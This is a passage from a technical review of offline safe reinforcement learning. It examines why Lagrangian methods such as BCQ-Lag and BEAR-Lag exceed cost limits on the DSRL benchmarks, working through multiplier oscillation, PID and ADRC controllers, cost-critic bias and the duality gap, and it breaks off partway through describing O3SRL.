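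| BallCircle | 0.73 / 2.53 | 0.76 / 2.62 | 0.89 / 2.84 | 0.70 / 0.45 |
| CarCircle | 0.59 / 3.39 | 0.79 / 3.25 | 0.80 / 2.89 | 0.76 / 0.89 |
| DroneCircle | 0.82 / 3.29 | 0.88 / 3.90 | 0.89 / 4.03 | 0.60 / 0.25 |

With the skewed data, both Lagrangian methods exceeded the cost limit on all six tasks. BCQ-Lag had a slightly lower cost than imitation on two tasks, and BEAR-Lag had a lower cost on one. A working penalty would have had plenty of excess cost to reduce on these six tasks.

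When trained on the generated data, BCQ-Lag stayed within the cost limit on all six. On CarCircle its cost fell by 73% and its reward by only 4%, so the skewed data contained enough information to learn a much better policy than BCQ-Lag learned from it directly. On DroneRun, however, its reward fell from 0.76 to 0.13. BEAR-Lag, trained on the skewed data, earned about as little reward there and still exceeded the cost limit.

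BCQ-Lag's results depended heavily on the quality of the generated data. When Yao and colleagues trained it on data from a conditional variational autoencoder, the type of model BCQ uses for imitation, it met the cost limit only on CarRun. The autoencoder produced nearly the same data whatever cost and reward they requested. They also tried sampling the better trajectories more often. This worked when the dataset was complete but failed on the tempting dataset, which lacks the trajectories that most should be sampled more often.

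The experiment shows that a data problem can be enough to cause BCQ-Lag's violations, since the learning method stayed the same. It leaves open whether the multiplier starts working once the data is good. OASIS chooses the requested cost according to the limit, so the limit has already shaped the data before BCQ-Lag trains on it. Plain imitation of the generated data might also have been safe, but the main comparison doesn't include that test.

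Yao and colleagues explain the failures on skewed data with a bound on how far a learned policy's discounted cost can be from that of the best safe policy:

cost gap ≤ (2 · c_max / (1 − γ)) · (d_states + d_actions).

c_max is the largest cost of a single step, d_states measures how much the recorded states differ from those the best safe policy would visit, and d_actions measures how much the two policies' actions differ. Both distances lie between 0 and 1. The bound supports the idea that data closer to the best safe policy is better, but it is very loose. With c_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the factor in front is 200, but a discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing once the two distances add up to 0.5.

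Yao and colleagues also tested BallCircle and CarCircle with complete data, with data that lacked rewarding trajectories, and with data that lacked the middle of the range. Most baselines still failed to learn a safe policy. However, each type of dataset had its own cost limit, so differences between these runs could come from the limit, the data, or both.

### One task in four experiments

Most of these results come from overlapping groups of researchers. All seven CDT authors also worked on DSRL, as did six of the eight OASIS authors. The CDT and OASIS experiments are new runs, since they used different data from DSRL, but they relied on much of the same expertise and probably the same code. OmniSafe's BCQ-Lag results, which cover two tasks at a single limit, are the only ones for that method that clearly come from other people's code and runs.

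Even within this small group, results for a single task can reverse. The table gives the raw cost on CarRun, calculated by multiplying the normalised cost by the cost limit.

| Experiment | Limit | BCQ-Lag | BEAR-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT paper | 10 | 32 | 1 |
| DSRL | 10, 20 and 40 | At most 4.5, 9 and 18 | About 133, if equal at all limits |
| OASIS, tempting data | 20 | 46 | 169 |
| FOCAL paper | 5 | 13 | Not tested |

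In the CDT paper, BCQ-Lag is unsafe on this task and BEAR-Lag is safe, while in DSRL the reverse is true. The cost limit can't explain the reversal, because at a limit of 10 BCQ-Lag's cost was 32 in the CDT paper and at most 4.5 in DSRL. The datasets and some of the network sizes differ, but chance alone may be enough to explain it. In OASIS, BCQ-Lag's normalised cost on CarRun was 2.31 with a standard deviation of 3.22 over three seeds. With that much variation, measuring the effect of the cost limit on a task like this would take far more than three training runs per limit.

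## Training curves: multipliers that swing instead of settling

DSRL's final scores can't show whether a multiplier settled at the wrong value or was still swinging when training stopped. Training curves can help tell these cases apart, and Xu and colleagues published some for BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag in 2021. Their versions use the ordinary multiplier update rather than OSRL's PID controller. The best-documented swings come from online training.

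### The 2021 experiments

Xu and colleagues used three simulated MuJoCo robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The cost of a step is the torque the robot applies to its joints, because high torque wears out motors. Each dataset has 2 million steps. The unsafe half came from PPO and the safe half from CPO, with a limit of 30 on discounted torque. The offline tests presumably use the same limit. With γ = 0.99, a steady torque of 0.3 per step would add up to 30.

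Xu and colleagues trained each method for 500,000 steps and ran its policy for 10 episodes after every 5,000 steps, which gives about 100 points per curve. They compared BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag with BC-Safe, CPQ and a 2019 method by Le and colleagues. CPQ did best and met the cost limit. BCQ-Lag did better than BEAR-Lag but had "zig-zag learning curves". The method by Le and colleagues diverged on all three robots. Xu and colleagues varied the cost limit only for CPQ.

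One explanation for BEAR-Lag's weak results is that its two multipliers rise in turn. When half of the dataset is high-torque behaviour, a higher safety multiplier λ pushes the policy away from that half, and so away from the recorded behaviour. The multiplier μ, which keeps the policy close to the data, then rises and pulls the policy back towards high torque, so λ has to rise again.

Xu and colleagues give a similar reason for BCQ-Lag's zig-zags, but it fits less well because BCQ-Lag has no second multiplier. A single multiplier can swing on its own. Poor cost estimates could also contribute, but the cost here depends only on the chosen action, so it should be easier to predict than the cost of leaving CarCircle's safety zone.

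The curves are fairly coarse evidence. With one point per 5,000 steps, a swing that takes less than 10,000 steps would look like noise. Averaging several runs also flattens swings that happen at different times in different runs. The curves plot evaluation scores instead of λ, so the only evidence that the multipliers rise by turns is the description in the text.

### Why a multiplier overshoots

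The ordinary update adds up past violations, so λ keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast. The multiplier therefore peaks just when such a large penalty is no longer necessary.

Suppose the cost limit is 20 and each policy update changes the cost by 20 · (1 − λ). At λ = 1, reward and penalty balance and the cost doesn't change. The ordinary update adds 0.05 to λ for each unit of cost above the limit and subtracts 0.05 for each unit below it. The table shows a run under this rule, starting from a cost of 40 and λ = 1, and then the same run with an added proportional term of 0.025 per unit of current excess.

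| Update | Cost, ordinary multiplier | New λ | Cost, with proportional term | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2.00 | 40.0 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 20 | 2.00 | 10.0 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.00 | 17.5 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.00 | 26.3 | 1.09 |
| 6 | 40 | 1.00 | 24.4 | 1.27 |
| 7 | 40 | 2.00 | 19.1 | 1.09 |

At update 2, the ordinary multiplier has brought the cost to the limit, but λ is still 2, so the next policy has a cost of 0. By the time λ has fallen back to 0, the cost is about to climb again, and update 7 repeats update 1. The cost averages 20 over the cycle, so a random mixture of the six policies would meet the limit. If a method keeps only the last policy, that policy's cost could be anywhere between 0 and 40. With the proportional term, the cost is within 1 of the limit after the same number of updates.

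Stooke and colleagues describe the same behaviour with an equation. Let x stand for the policy's parameters, f(x) for the negative of its reward and g(x) for its cost minus the limit. In continuous time, learning follows

ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g and λ̇ = αg,

where a dot marks a rate of change and α is the multiplier's learning rate. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

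This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy towards the limit, and Aẋ acts as friction. Platt and Barr showed in 1988 that the system converges if A is positive definite, meaning that the friction always opposes the motion. With neural-network policies, A may not be positive definite. In the table's example, cost and reward are both linear in the parameter, so A is zero and the swing never dies down.

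A proportional term of strength β changes the friction matrix from A to A + β∇g∇gᵀ. The added matrix is positive semidefinite, so it never reduces friction in any direction.

### How well damping works online

Stooke and colleagues found overshoot or slow-settling swings in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried with an ordinary multiplier. In one of them, DoggoButton1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints has to reach buttons while avoiding hazards. With K_I = 0.01 and no proportional term, the episode cost oscillated during training, and λ lagged a quarter of a cycle behind it. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 damped the swings at all four cost limits they tested, from 50 to 200.

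Making an ordinary multiplier update faster can also remove the swings, but it lowers the reward. On DoggoGoal2, a navigation task, raising K_I, which controls the update speed, made the swings shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but returns fell at the highest settings. On DoggoButton1 with K_I = 0.1, cost's share of the objective, λ/(1 + λ), jumped between its extremes. A lower K_I of 0.001 with a proportional term kept that share fairly steady, so the policy could keep learning from reward.

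The proportional term reduced total violations during training on all four tasks tested, averaged over four runs per setting, as long as K_I was below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated.

OSRL's K_P of 0.1 is lower than the 0.25 and 1 used in most of these tests. The cost critic's smaller scale may weaken it further, to the equivalent of about 0.01 in a 1,000-step episode. This doesn't prove that OSRL's controller is too weak, because reward scales differ too, but the test results can't be used to justify OSRL's gains.

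A stronger controller isn't always better. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which introduced the task suite, warns that the multiplier oscillates if K_P is too large and responds slowly if K_P is too small. A large K_D makes the multiplier too sensitive to noise in the episode costs.

The integral term builds up especially quickly when the limit is tight and the first policies are unsafe. To counter this, *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the running sum with a weighted average,

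I ← I + w(Δ − I),

where Δ is the current excess cost and w sets how fast old violations fade. If the excess stays at 1, I now approaches 1 instead of growing without end. But the average also fades to zero when the cost sits exactly at the limit, and the penalty fades with it. In the table's example, the policy needs λ = 1 to stay put. With the same two gains, 0.05 and 0.025, the weighted average could supply that only if the cost settled 1/0.075, or about 13, above the limit.

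### The multiplier's learning rate

The online tests most useful for understanding offline methods are those in which a cost critic sets λ. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran such a method on six tasks with five seeds each. Like an offline method, it learns from stored experience, but it also keeps collecting new data. The multiplier's swings showed up in the learning curves, and raising its learning rate could make performance much worse. The effect was strongest in a variant where a neural network sets a separate λ for each state. They recommend updating the multiplier far more slowly than the policy, and set its learning rate to 0.00001, one-thirtieth of the policy's 0.0003.

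Even with the slow rate, results depended on the task. On SpeedLimit, where a four-legged robot must run without going too fast, the method still incurred a cost on 27% of steps (95% confidence interval ±14 percentage points), compared with 95% for an unconstrained learner. On a pole-balancing task, the multiplier cut the share of steps with a cost from 13% to 0.03%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a fixed penalty weight of 5 on SpeedLimit. It reduced the cost rate to 5% and earned more reward than the learned multiplier, 1,016 against 897. The fixed penalty applies only when the predicted cost is above the limit, so in theory any weight at least as large as the largest λ the task needs leads to the same best policy. A multiplier also rewards the policy for getting further below the limit, so its value has to be right. The two methods therefore differ in the form of the penalty as well as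 in whether its weight is fixed, but the result does show that this task allows a better policy than the one trained with the multiplier.

### Controllers that go beyond PID

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It differs from PID in two ways. An observer estimates the combined effect of everything that disturbs the cost, such as noise and policy changes, and the controller compensates for it. The controller also lowers the limit smoothly from the current cost to the real limit.

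Four online algorithms were each trained with the ordinary, PID and ADRC multipliers. This table shows the share of training that each combination spent above the cost limit on a box-pushing task and a navigation task.

| Algorithm | Task | Ordinary | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | CarPush | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO | RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO | CarPush | 55% | 45% | 29% |
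| TRPO | RacecarGoal | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG | CarPush | 66% | 52% | 47% |
| DDPG | RacecarGoal | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3 | CarPush | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| TD3 | RacecarGoal | 75% | 73% | 71% |

PID beat the ordinary multiplier in seven of the eight cases, usually by a modest margin. DDPG and TD3 reuse stored experience, which makes them more like offline methods than PPO and TRPO are. Neither controller helped DDPG and TD3 much on RacecarGoal, but both did on CarPush.

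The violation rates are noisy. TRPO with an ordinary multiplier violated the limit during 64% of training on RacecarGoal in this comparison, but during 87% in the same paper's tests of ADRC's settings. In a separate test with PPO, ADRC's violation rate was 33% with gradual tightening of the limit and 65% without it, so much of the benefit there came from starting with a looser limit.

Zhang and colleagues also tested final policies on a swimming robot. With PPO, ADRC had a violation rate of 14%, compared with 28% for PID, and a slightly lower reward (29.4 versus 30.1). With TRPO, ADRC had a violation rate of 12%, compared with 38% for PID, and a higher reward (36.3 versus 28.7).

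Giving every state its own multiplier makes swings harder to control. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that when a network raises λ in one state, it also raises it in similar states, including safe ones near a hazard. When the policy moves to other states, the network can also lose penalties that are still needed. To counter these problems, they add a squared penalty that responds immediately to the current violation, and train the network to match a calculated target for λ.

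The paper compared it with several other methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 4 million steps per run. An ordinary multiplier swung badly with or without the network. A PID multiplier reduced the swings but often lowered the final reward. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Spoor and colleagues as evidence that PID often fails to beat the ordinary update. So even online, where PID has accurate feedback, the case for it is weaker than the results of Stooke and colleagues suggest.

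### What carries over to offline training

Online studies count violations during training because a robot in the real world causes harm while it learns. Xu and colleagues point out that offline training avoids this harm, since the robot doesn't move until training is over. An offline method could swing for 90% of training and still be fine if it settled before the end. The total violation count reported by Stooke and colleagues and the violation rates in the ADRC table therefore matter little offline. The swimming-robot results are more relevant because they come from final policies.

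Swings in the multiplier matter offline if they last until training stops, because different seeds would then stop at different points in the cycle. BCQ-Lag's scores vary a lot between seeds on some tasks, such as CarRun in the tests by Yao and colleagues, but cost critics with different errors would produce the same kind of variation.

A multiplier that adds up a critic's estimated violations can overshoot just like one that adds up violations measured from fresh data. The critic may make the overshoot worse, because it needs many training steps to learn the new policy's cost after the policy changes. If the estimate were one update old in the example above, the ordinary multiplier would still receive a cost of 40 at update 2 and raise λ to 3 instead of leaving it at 2.

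Damping can reduce these swings, but it doesn't correct errors in the critic's cost predictions, which λ depends on. Suppose the critic underestimates every policy's cost by 15. With either multiplier in the table, the true cost would then center on 35 instead of 20. The ordinary multiplier would produce true costs of 55, 35, 15, 15, 35 and 55, so two of the six policies would meet the limit. With the proportional term, the cost would settle at 35, and every policy after that would break the limit, leaving the user no safe policy to stop at. If the critic instead overestimated by 15, the damped cost would settle at 5, well below the limit.

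It is still unclear whether OSRL's PID multipliers swing. Liu and colleagues' results table leaves out λ, Xu and colleagues tested the older update, and all the PID studies above used online training. None of these sources includes a curve of λ for OSRL's BCQ-Lag or BEAR-Lag, though one may exist elsewhere. If λ, the estimated cost and the true cost rose and fell together, the controller would be the likely problem. If λ were steady and the estimated cost stayed at the limit while the true cost was far above it, the problem would be the critic, and better controller gains would not help.

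## Why the limit is missed: cost estimates and the duality gap

Liu and colleagues attribute the failures of BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag to errors in the cost critic, which remove the penalty when the cost estimate is too low and make it excessive when the estimate is too high. Optimisation theory offers a second possible explanation. A multiplier method solves a penalised problem instead of the constrained one, and the single policy it ends with can be a poor solution to the constrained problem even if every cost estimate is exact. The two explanations predict different patterns in the benchmark scores, so the scores can partly distinguish between them.

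### What a biased estimate does to the final cost

Suppose the estimate is always a fraction f of the policy's true cost, so that Ĉ = f·C. The multiplier λ stops moving at a positive value only when the estimate equals the limit. Then

f·C = κ, and so C/κ = 1/f.

If the critic predicts f times the true cost, the normalised cost settles at 1/f, so a critic that predicts half the true cost leaves the policy at twice the limit. BCQ-Lag's average cost of 3.29 in Safety-Gymnasium would require an f of about 0.30, and BEAR-Lag's 0.39 in MetaDrive would require the critic to overestimate cost by a factor of about 2.6. These values only illustrate how large the errors would have to be. Liu and colleagues did not measure critic error to support their explanation, and the calculation assumes that λ has settled.

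If λ has fallen to zero instead, the estimate can be anywhere below the limit, and f can take any value up to κ/C. A cost of 3.29 still implies an f of 0.30 or less. A cost of 0.39 is much less informative because it is consistent with any f up to 2.6, including that of an exact critic. BEAR-Lag's MetaDrive policies could have a low cost simply because they never learned to drive.

BCQ-Lag's cost of 18.21 on HalfCheetahVelocity needs an f of 0.055 or less. If λ had settled at a positive value on Walker2dVelocity, the cost of 0.17 on that task would need an f of 5.9, more than 100 times as large. The errors would then have to differ greatly between the two tasks, even though both require a robot to run under a speed limit. It is more likely that λ had dropped to zero on Walker2dVelocity, where other methods also combined high reward with low cost.

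Some of the error may come from the conversion of the limit rather than the network. In the earlier example of a car that spends its last 80 steps outside the safety zone, even a perfect critic combined with the simple conversion treats a cost of 80 as about 19, which gives an f of 0.24. If the costs are spread evenly, averaging over all steps gives an f of 0.72.

The critic's error could also be a fixed amount instead of a fraction. At Safety-Gymnasium's limits of 20, 40 and 80, an f of 0.30 would lead to costs of about 66, 132 and 263, each 3.29 times its limit. A critic that underestimates cost by a fixed 78.5 would lead to costs of about 99, 119 and 159, and dividing these by their limits also gives an average of 3.29. The published averages fit both patterns, but results for each limit would show which is closer.

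### Why the errors should lean towards underestimates

A critic can be right on average and still underestimate the cost of the actions that the policy chooses. Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 20, and the critic's predictions scatter around 20 with a standard deviation of 5. If the policy picks the action with the lowest predicted cost, that prediction averages about 12.3, so f is about 12.3/20, or 0.62. The low estimate then enters the training targets for earlier steps.

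This selection effect is consistent with BCQ-Lag's violations, but it doesn't produce overestimates, which must come from another source, such as a critic deliberately made pessimistic. Xu and colleagues trained CPQ's cost critic to assign high values to out-of-distribution actions, and the inflated values tended to spread to nearby recorded actions. In preliminary experiments, updating the policy with this critic and a multiplier did not work well, so CPQ uses the critic only to classify actions as safe or unsafe. Xu and colleagues give no figures for the failed version, so this is weak evidence that overestimates harm a multiplier method.

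CPQ has no cost multiplier, yet it shows both failures on DSRL. On CarButton2, it earned a reward of 0.37 at 12.51 times the cost limit. On an easy MetaDrive road with sparse traffic, it earned −0.06 at 0.07 times the limit. Like BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, CPQ learns a cost critic, so the critic is a more likely common cause than the multiplier.

### Point estimates and upper bounds

The most direct test would compare predicted with measured cost for the same policies. In a related test, *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) changes how an algorithm uses its cost estimate and measures the cost of the resulting policy.

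COptiDICE learns a weight w(s, a) instead of an ordinary cost critic. The weight is how often action a in state s would occur under the new policy, divided by how often that pair occurs in the data. The cost estimate is the average of w·c over the recorded steps, where c is the cost of each step. For example, if 5% of recorded steps have a cost of 1, the rest have a cost of 0, and the new policy would take the costly steps twice as often, the estimated cost per step is 0.1.

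The simple version of the algorithm keeps this point estimate at or below the limit. The full version constrains an upper bound instead. It computes the bound by reweighting the data to make the estimated cost as high as possible, while keeping the weights consistent with the dynamics and within a distance ε of the original data. When ε is zero, the bound equals the point estimate, and a larger ε gives a more cautious policy.

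Lee and colleagues first tested both versions on 10,000 small, randomly generated CMDPs with a cost limit of 0.1. The datasets had between 10 and 2,000 trajectories, collected by a policy whose cost was either 0.09 or 0.11. One baseline estimated the CMDP from the data and solved it by linear programming. With very few trajectories, its policy far exceeded the limit in the real environment.

That baseline rules out most other explanations for the violation. A linear program has no multiplier that could still be oscillating when training stops, and a tabular policy can represent any action probabilities. The violation must therefore come from errors in the estimated CMDP.

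Staying close to the data helped when the data came from the safe policy. When it came from the policy with a cost of 0.11, all the baselines far exceeded the cost limit, and only the version with the upper bound generally met it.

The next experiments used simulated robots, with five runs per task and data in which 80% of the trajectories were safe. The version that used a point estimate of the cost often exceeded the limit. The version that used an upper bound on the cost met it more reliably and earned much more reward than imitation.

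C-CRR adds a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier to an offline method, as BCQ-Lag does. In tests on three robots, it had a lower cost than imitation but clearly less reward. A further test on one of them, Walker, reduced the share of safe trajectories from 80% to 50% and then 20%. The costs of all the methods rose, and the multiplier was not enough to keep C-CRR within the limit.

These experiments measure the cost of the trained policies, not the gap between estimated and true cost, so they don't give a value for f. They show that a method can satisfy the limit by its own cost estimate and still exceed it when its policy is run. A safety margin in the estimate can help, but it has to be larger than the error. In DSRL, COptiDICE exceeded the limit on 30 of the 38 tasks, including all nine MetaDrive tasks. BCQ-Lag also exceeded it on 30 tasks.

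### Why the constrained problem has no duality gap

The second explanation is the duality gap. For a given λ, let d(λ) be the highest value of R(π) − λ(C(π) − κ) over all policies, and let P* be the highest reward of any policy within the limit. Any policy within the limit has C(π) − κ ≤ 0, so its penalised score is at least its reward, and d(λ) is never below P*. Training searches for the λ that minimises d(λ). The duality gap is D* − P*, where D* is that minimum.

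*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy has a cost strictly below the limit κ. The second requirement, called *Slater's condition*, fails if κ is 0 and costs are never negative, but every limit in DSRL is positive.

The total reward and cost of an episode are complicated functions of the policy's action probabilities, so the proof instead describes a policy by its *occupation measure*, the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. Total reward and total cost are weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, some policy has shares that are exactly the average of theirs.

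That policy usually has to randomise. Suppose a fast policy spends 2 units of discounted time in some state, always accelerating, and a careful policy spends 1 unit there, always braking. Choosing between them with a fair coin at the start of each episode gives, on average, 1 unit of accelerating and 0.5 units of braking in that state. A single policy has the same expected reward and cost as the coin toss if it accelerates there with probability ⅔ and sets its probabilities in every other state the same way. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities would instead give ½, and generally a different expected reward and cost.

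Because of this, the best reward at a limit halfway between two others is at least the average of the best rewards at those two, so the best reward is a concave function of the limit. Together with Slater's condition, this makes the duality gap zero. Chemingui and colleagues reach the same conclusion by optimising over probability distributions on policies, which works because expected reward and cost are linear in those probabilities.

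Offline methods add terms that keep the policy near the data, and some of these terms preserve a zero duality gap. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a zero gap for OptiDICE, the method that COptiDICE extends. OptiDICE's penalty for leaving the data is convex in the occupation measure. BEAR-Lag instead sets a limit on MMD. Paternain and colleagues say that their theorems do not guarantee a zero gap with a limit on the divergence between policies, although they would not be surprised if the proof could be adapted.

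Uncertain dynamics can also create a duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere between two bounds and the policy has to allow for the worst case. The gap is positive in this example and disappears when the two bounds are equal. DSRL uses ordinary CMDPs, which have one fixed set of dynamics.

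### Three policies and a limit of 10

A zero gap does not mean that the learner ends with a good policy. Suppose the limit is 10 and a learner can choose among three policies:

- *cautious*, with reward 4 and cost 0
- *balanced*, with reward 5.5 and cost 10
- *risky*, with reward 10 and cost 30

The next table gives each policy's penalised score, R − λ(C − 10).

| λ | Cautious | Balanced | Risky | Learner picks |
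|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 10.0 | Risky |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 8.0 | Risky |
| 0.19 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 6.2 | Risky |
| 0.2 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | Cautious or risky |
| 0.21 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 5.8 | Cautious |
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | Cautious |

The lowest of the winning scores is 6, at λ = 0.2, so D* is 6. If the learner may use only one of the three policies, its highest reward within the limit is 5.5, from the balanced policy, and the gap is 0.5. If it may mix them, it can run the cautious policy with probability ⅔ and the risky one with probability ⅓. The expected cost is then exactly 10 and the expected reward is 6, so the gap is zero, as the theorem requires.

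The learner never picks the balanced policy because, at every λ, either the cautious or the risky policy scores higher. When λ is just below 0.2, it picks the risky policy, which has three times the permitted cost. When λ is just above 0.2, it picks the cautious policy, which is over-conservative because the balanced one earns 5.5 within the same limit. Training therefore leads to a violation or to lost reward, depending on which side of 0.2 λ is on when training stops, even though every cost estimate in the example is exact.

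### A multiplier can settle while the policy keeps switching

Smaller updates of λ do not solve this problem. Suppose λ changes by 0.001 for each unit of cost above or below the limit. Starting from 0.195, the learner picks the risky policy, whose excess of 20 raises λ to 0.215. It then picks the cautious policy twice, which lowers λ first to 0.205 and then to 0.195. This cycle repeats, so the learner picks one risky policy for every two cautious ones, which is the best mixture. A smaller update keeps λ closer to 0.2, but the policy still switches between the same two extremes. This switching would occur even without the delayed response that causes the overshooting multipliers described earlier.

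*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which even the correct multipliers do not help. An agent moves among three rooms. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of the two outer rooms, and otherwise as much time as possible in the middle one. From the middle room it must move to an outer room, and from an outer room it can stay or return to the middle. The agent can solve the problem by choosing at random between the two moves available in each room, which leads it to spend a third of its time in each.

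With a multiplier on each outer room, the penalised reward per step is 1 in the middle room and λ₁ or λ₂ in the outer ones. The solution to the dual problem is λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. Every room then gives the same reward, so every policy has the same score, including one that never leaves the first outer room. The duality gap is zero, but maximising the penalised reward does not single out the right policy.

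Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that if an agent keeps updating its multipliers while it operates, then over a long run it meets its constraints with probability 1 and its average reward is close to the best possible. The guarantee does not apply to a policy taken from any single update. Their algorithm therefore gives the policy the current multipliers as an extra input and keeps updating them after training, using the rewards the agent collects. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag are tested with one fixed policy and no further updates.

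The method of Chemingui and colleagues has the same mismatch between theory and practice. Their theorem applies to an average over all the policies produced during training, but storing them would take too much memory, so the practical version returns only the last one. That version still met a limit of 5 on all eight Bullet tasks, so keeping only the last policy risks violations but doesn't always cause them.

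### Other reasons for falling short

The theorem also assumes that the learner can represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues extend it to policies with a fixed number of parameters, such as neural networks. If such a policy can match any other to within ε in every state, the dual value falls short of P* by at most

(B₀ + ‖λ‖ · B) · ε / (1 − γ),

where B₀ and B are the largest sizes of a single step's reward and cost, and ‖λ‖ is the sum of the multipliers that solve a slightly stricter version of the problem. With both bounds at 1, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and λ = 1, the loss is at most 2, when the discounted reward can be as high as 100. With λ = 30 the bound grows to 31, so a limited policy class can do more damage when the constraint needs a heavy penalty.

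Common policy networks do not meet this assumption well. As Paternain and colleagues point out, they usually output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. Liu and colleagues use such Gaussian policies for the Q-learning methods in OSRL. If an action of −1 is careful driving and 1 is fast driving, a Gaussian policy that should choose between them has to spread its actions over the whole range in between. BCQ-Lag's decoder is less limited because it can produce two separate groups of actions.

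Incomplete optimisation can also leave a duality gap. Paternain and colleagues tested this in a grid world where an agent can reach its goal over a short, unsafe bridge or by a longer, safe route. The agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they found the best path exactly after each multiplier update, the duality gap almost vanished. When they took a single policy-gradient step per update, the gap shrank more slowly and approached only a neighbourhood of zero. The agent learned to take the safe route in both cases.

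They also grouped neighbouring grid cells so that the policy had to act identically within each group. The gap grew with group size, and with very large groups the agent could not learn a successful policy. This duality gap was measured, but only on one small problem in which the agent could try out its policies.

Offline training adds estimation error to these difficulties. Lee and colleagues point out that a method like BCQ-Lag has to solve three problems at once, for the critic, the actor and the multiplier, and that errors from out-of-distribution actions make this less stable. Chemingui and colleagues note that estimating the cost of a new policy after every multiplier update can compound the errors during training.

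Finally, the data may contain too little information for any estimator to be accurate. Xu and colleagues note that the guarantees Le and colleagues prove for reward and constraints depend on sufficiently exploratory data. In the theorem of Chemingui and colleagues, the error from offline learning typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded examples, provided the examples cover the relevant behaviour well. Halving the error then takes four times as much data. If the recordings omit that behaviour, collecting more recordings like them doesn't help.

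The table lists a test that would help to identify each cause.

| Cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Policy class | Allow a richer distribution of actions and keep the critics |
| Unfinished optimisation | Train for longer on the same data |
| Last iterate instead of a mixture | Run saved policies at random and compare their average cost with the last policy's |
| Critic error | Compare predicted costs with costs measured in the simulator |
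| Data coverage | Add recordings of the behaviour that the learned policy prefers |

### What the DSRL scores can separate

Liu and colleagues don't compute a duality gap for any DSRL task. That would require the best reward within the limit and the lowest penalised value, and they report neither. The benchmark's violations and lost reward are both compatible with several of the causes above, but some patterns in the scores fit one cause better than another.

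Switching between extreme policies should not raise the average cost. In the three-policy example, the average cost over a full cycle is exactly 10. If training runs stop at random points in such a cycle, some final policies will be far over the limit and others far under it, but their normalised costs should average about 1. BCQ-Lag's average normalised cost is between 2 and just over 3 in every suite. Switching may add to the differences between seeds, but if the cost estimates are exact, it can't explain averages that high.

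The size of the penalty is a second clue. Suppose BCQ-Lag's estimates were exact and its cost stayed at 3.29 times a limit of 20 in a 1,000-step task. On the critic's scale, the limit is 2.00, so the excess is 4.58. With OSRL's gains and an update at every gradient step, λ would reach about 2,750 after 200,000 updates. Even if the excess appeared only in the last 2,000 updates, λ would reach about 28, and reward would have less than 4% of the weight.

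A policy trained under such a penalty should give up reward to reduce cost. On 23 of the 38 tasks, however, BCQ-Lag had a higher cost than imitation and at least as much reward. It is more likely that λ was small because the estimated cost was near or below the limit. This supports Liu and colleagues' account of the violations, as long as "estimate" includes converting the limit and averaging over recorded states. The argument is not conclusive, because BCQ-Lag can change each decoded action only slightly, so even a very large λ might leave much of its behaviour unchanged.

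The HalfCheetahVelocity results suggest the same thing. BCQ-Lag's normalised reward was 0.05 higher than CDT's, but its normalised cost was 18.2 higher. With accurate estimates, the Lagrangian objective would favour BCQ-Lag's policy only if the penalty per unit of normalised cost were less than 0.003 units of normalised reward. Either the penalty must have been close to zero, or the critic's estimates must have left out most of the cost.

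Some of BEAR-Lag's policies are not good solutions for any value of λ. On BallRun, CDT had more reward and less cost than BEAR-Lag, with a reward of 0.39 and a cost of 1.16 times the limit. A policy with more reward and less cost has a higher penalised score at every λ, so a learner that maximised the true penalised score would not produce BEAR-Lag's policy. The problem on BallRun must lie in the critics, the optimisation, the data or BEAR's closeness constraint, not in the choice between extreme policies.

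BEAR-Lag's near-zero rewards in MetaDrive are harder to diagnose because they could result from an overestimated cost, two large multipliers or a policy that never learned to drive.

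## Experiments that keep the multiplier and change another part

Maximising reward minus λ times cost can work on recorded data, even though BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag fail with this objective. O3SRL, a method from Chemingui and colleagues, keeps the objective but uses a different base learner and a different rule for λ, and it met a cost limit of 5 on all eight Bullet tasks. Further tests, most of which change one part of O3SRL at a time, help to show where the improvement comes from.

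### How O3SRL sets the penalty

O3SRL restricts λ to a few values between 0 and 5, five of them by default. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw one of the values at random, using the current probabilities (equal at first).
2. Replace each recorded reward r with r − λ(c − (1 − γ)κ).
3. Run ten gradient steps of an ordinary offline learner on the relabelled data.
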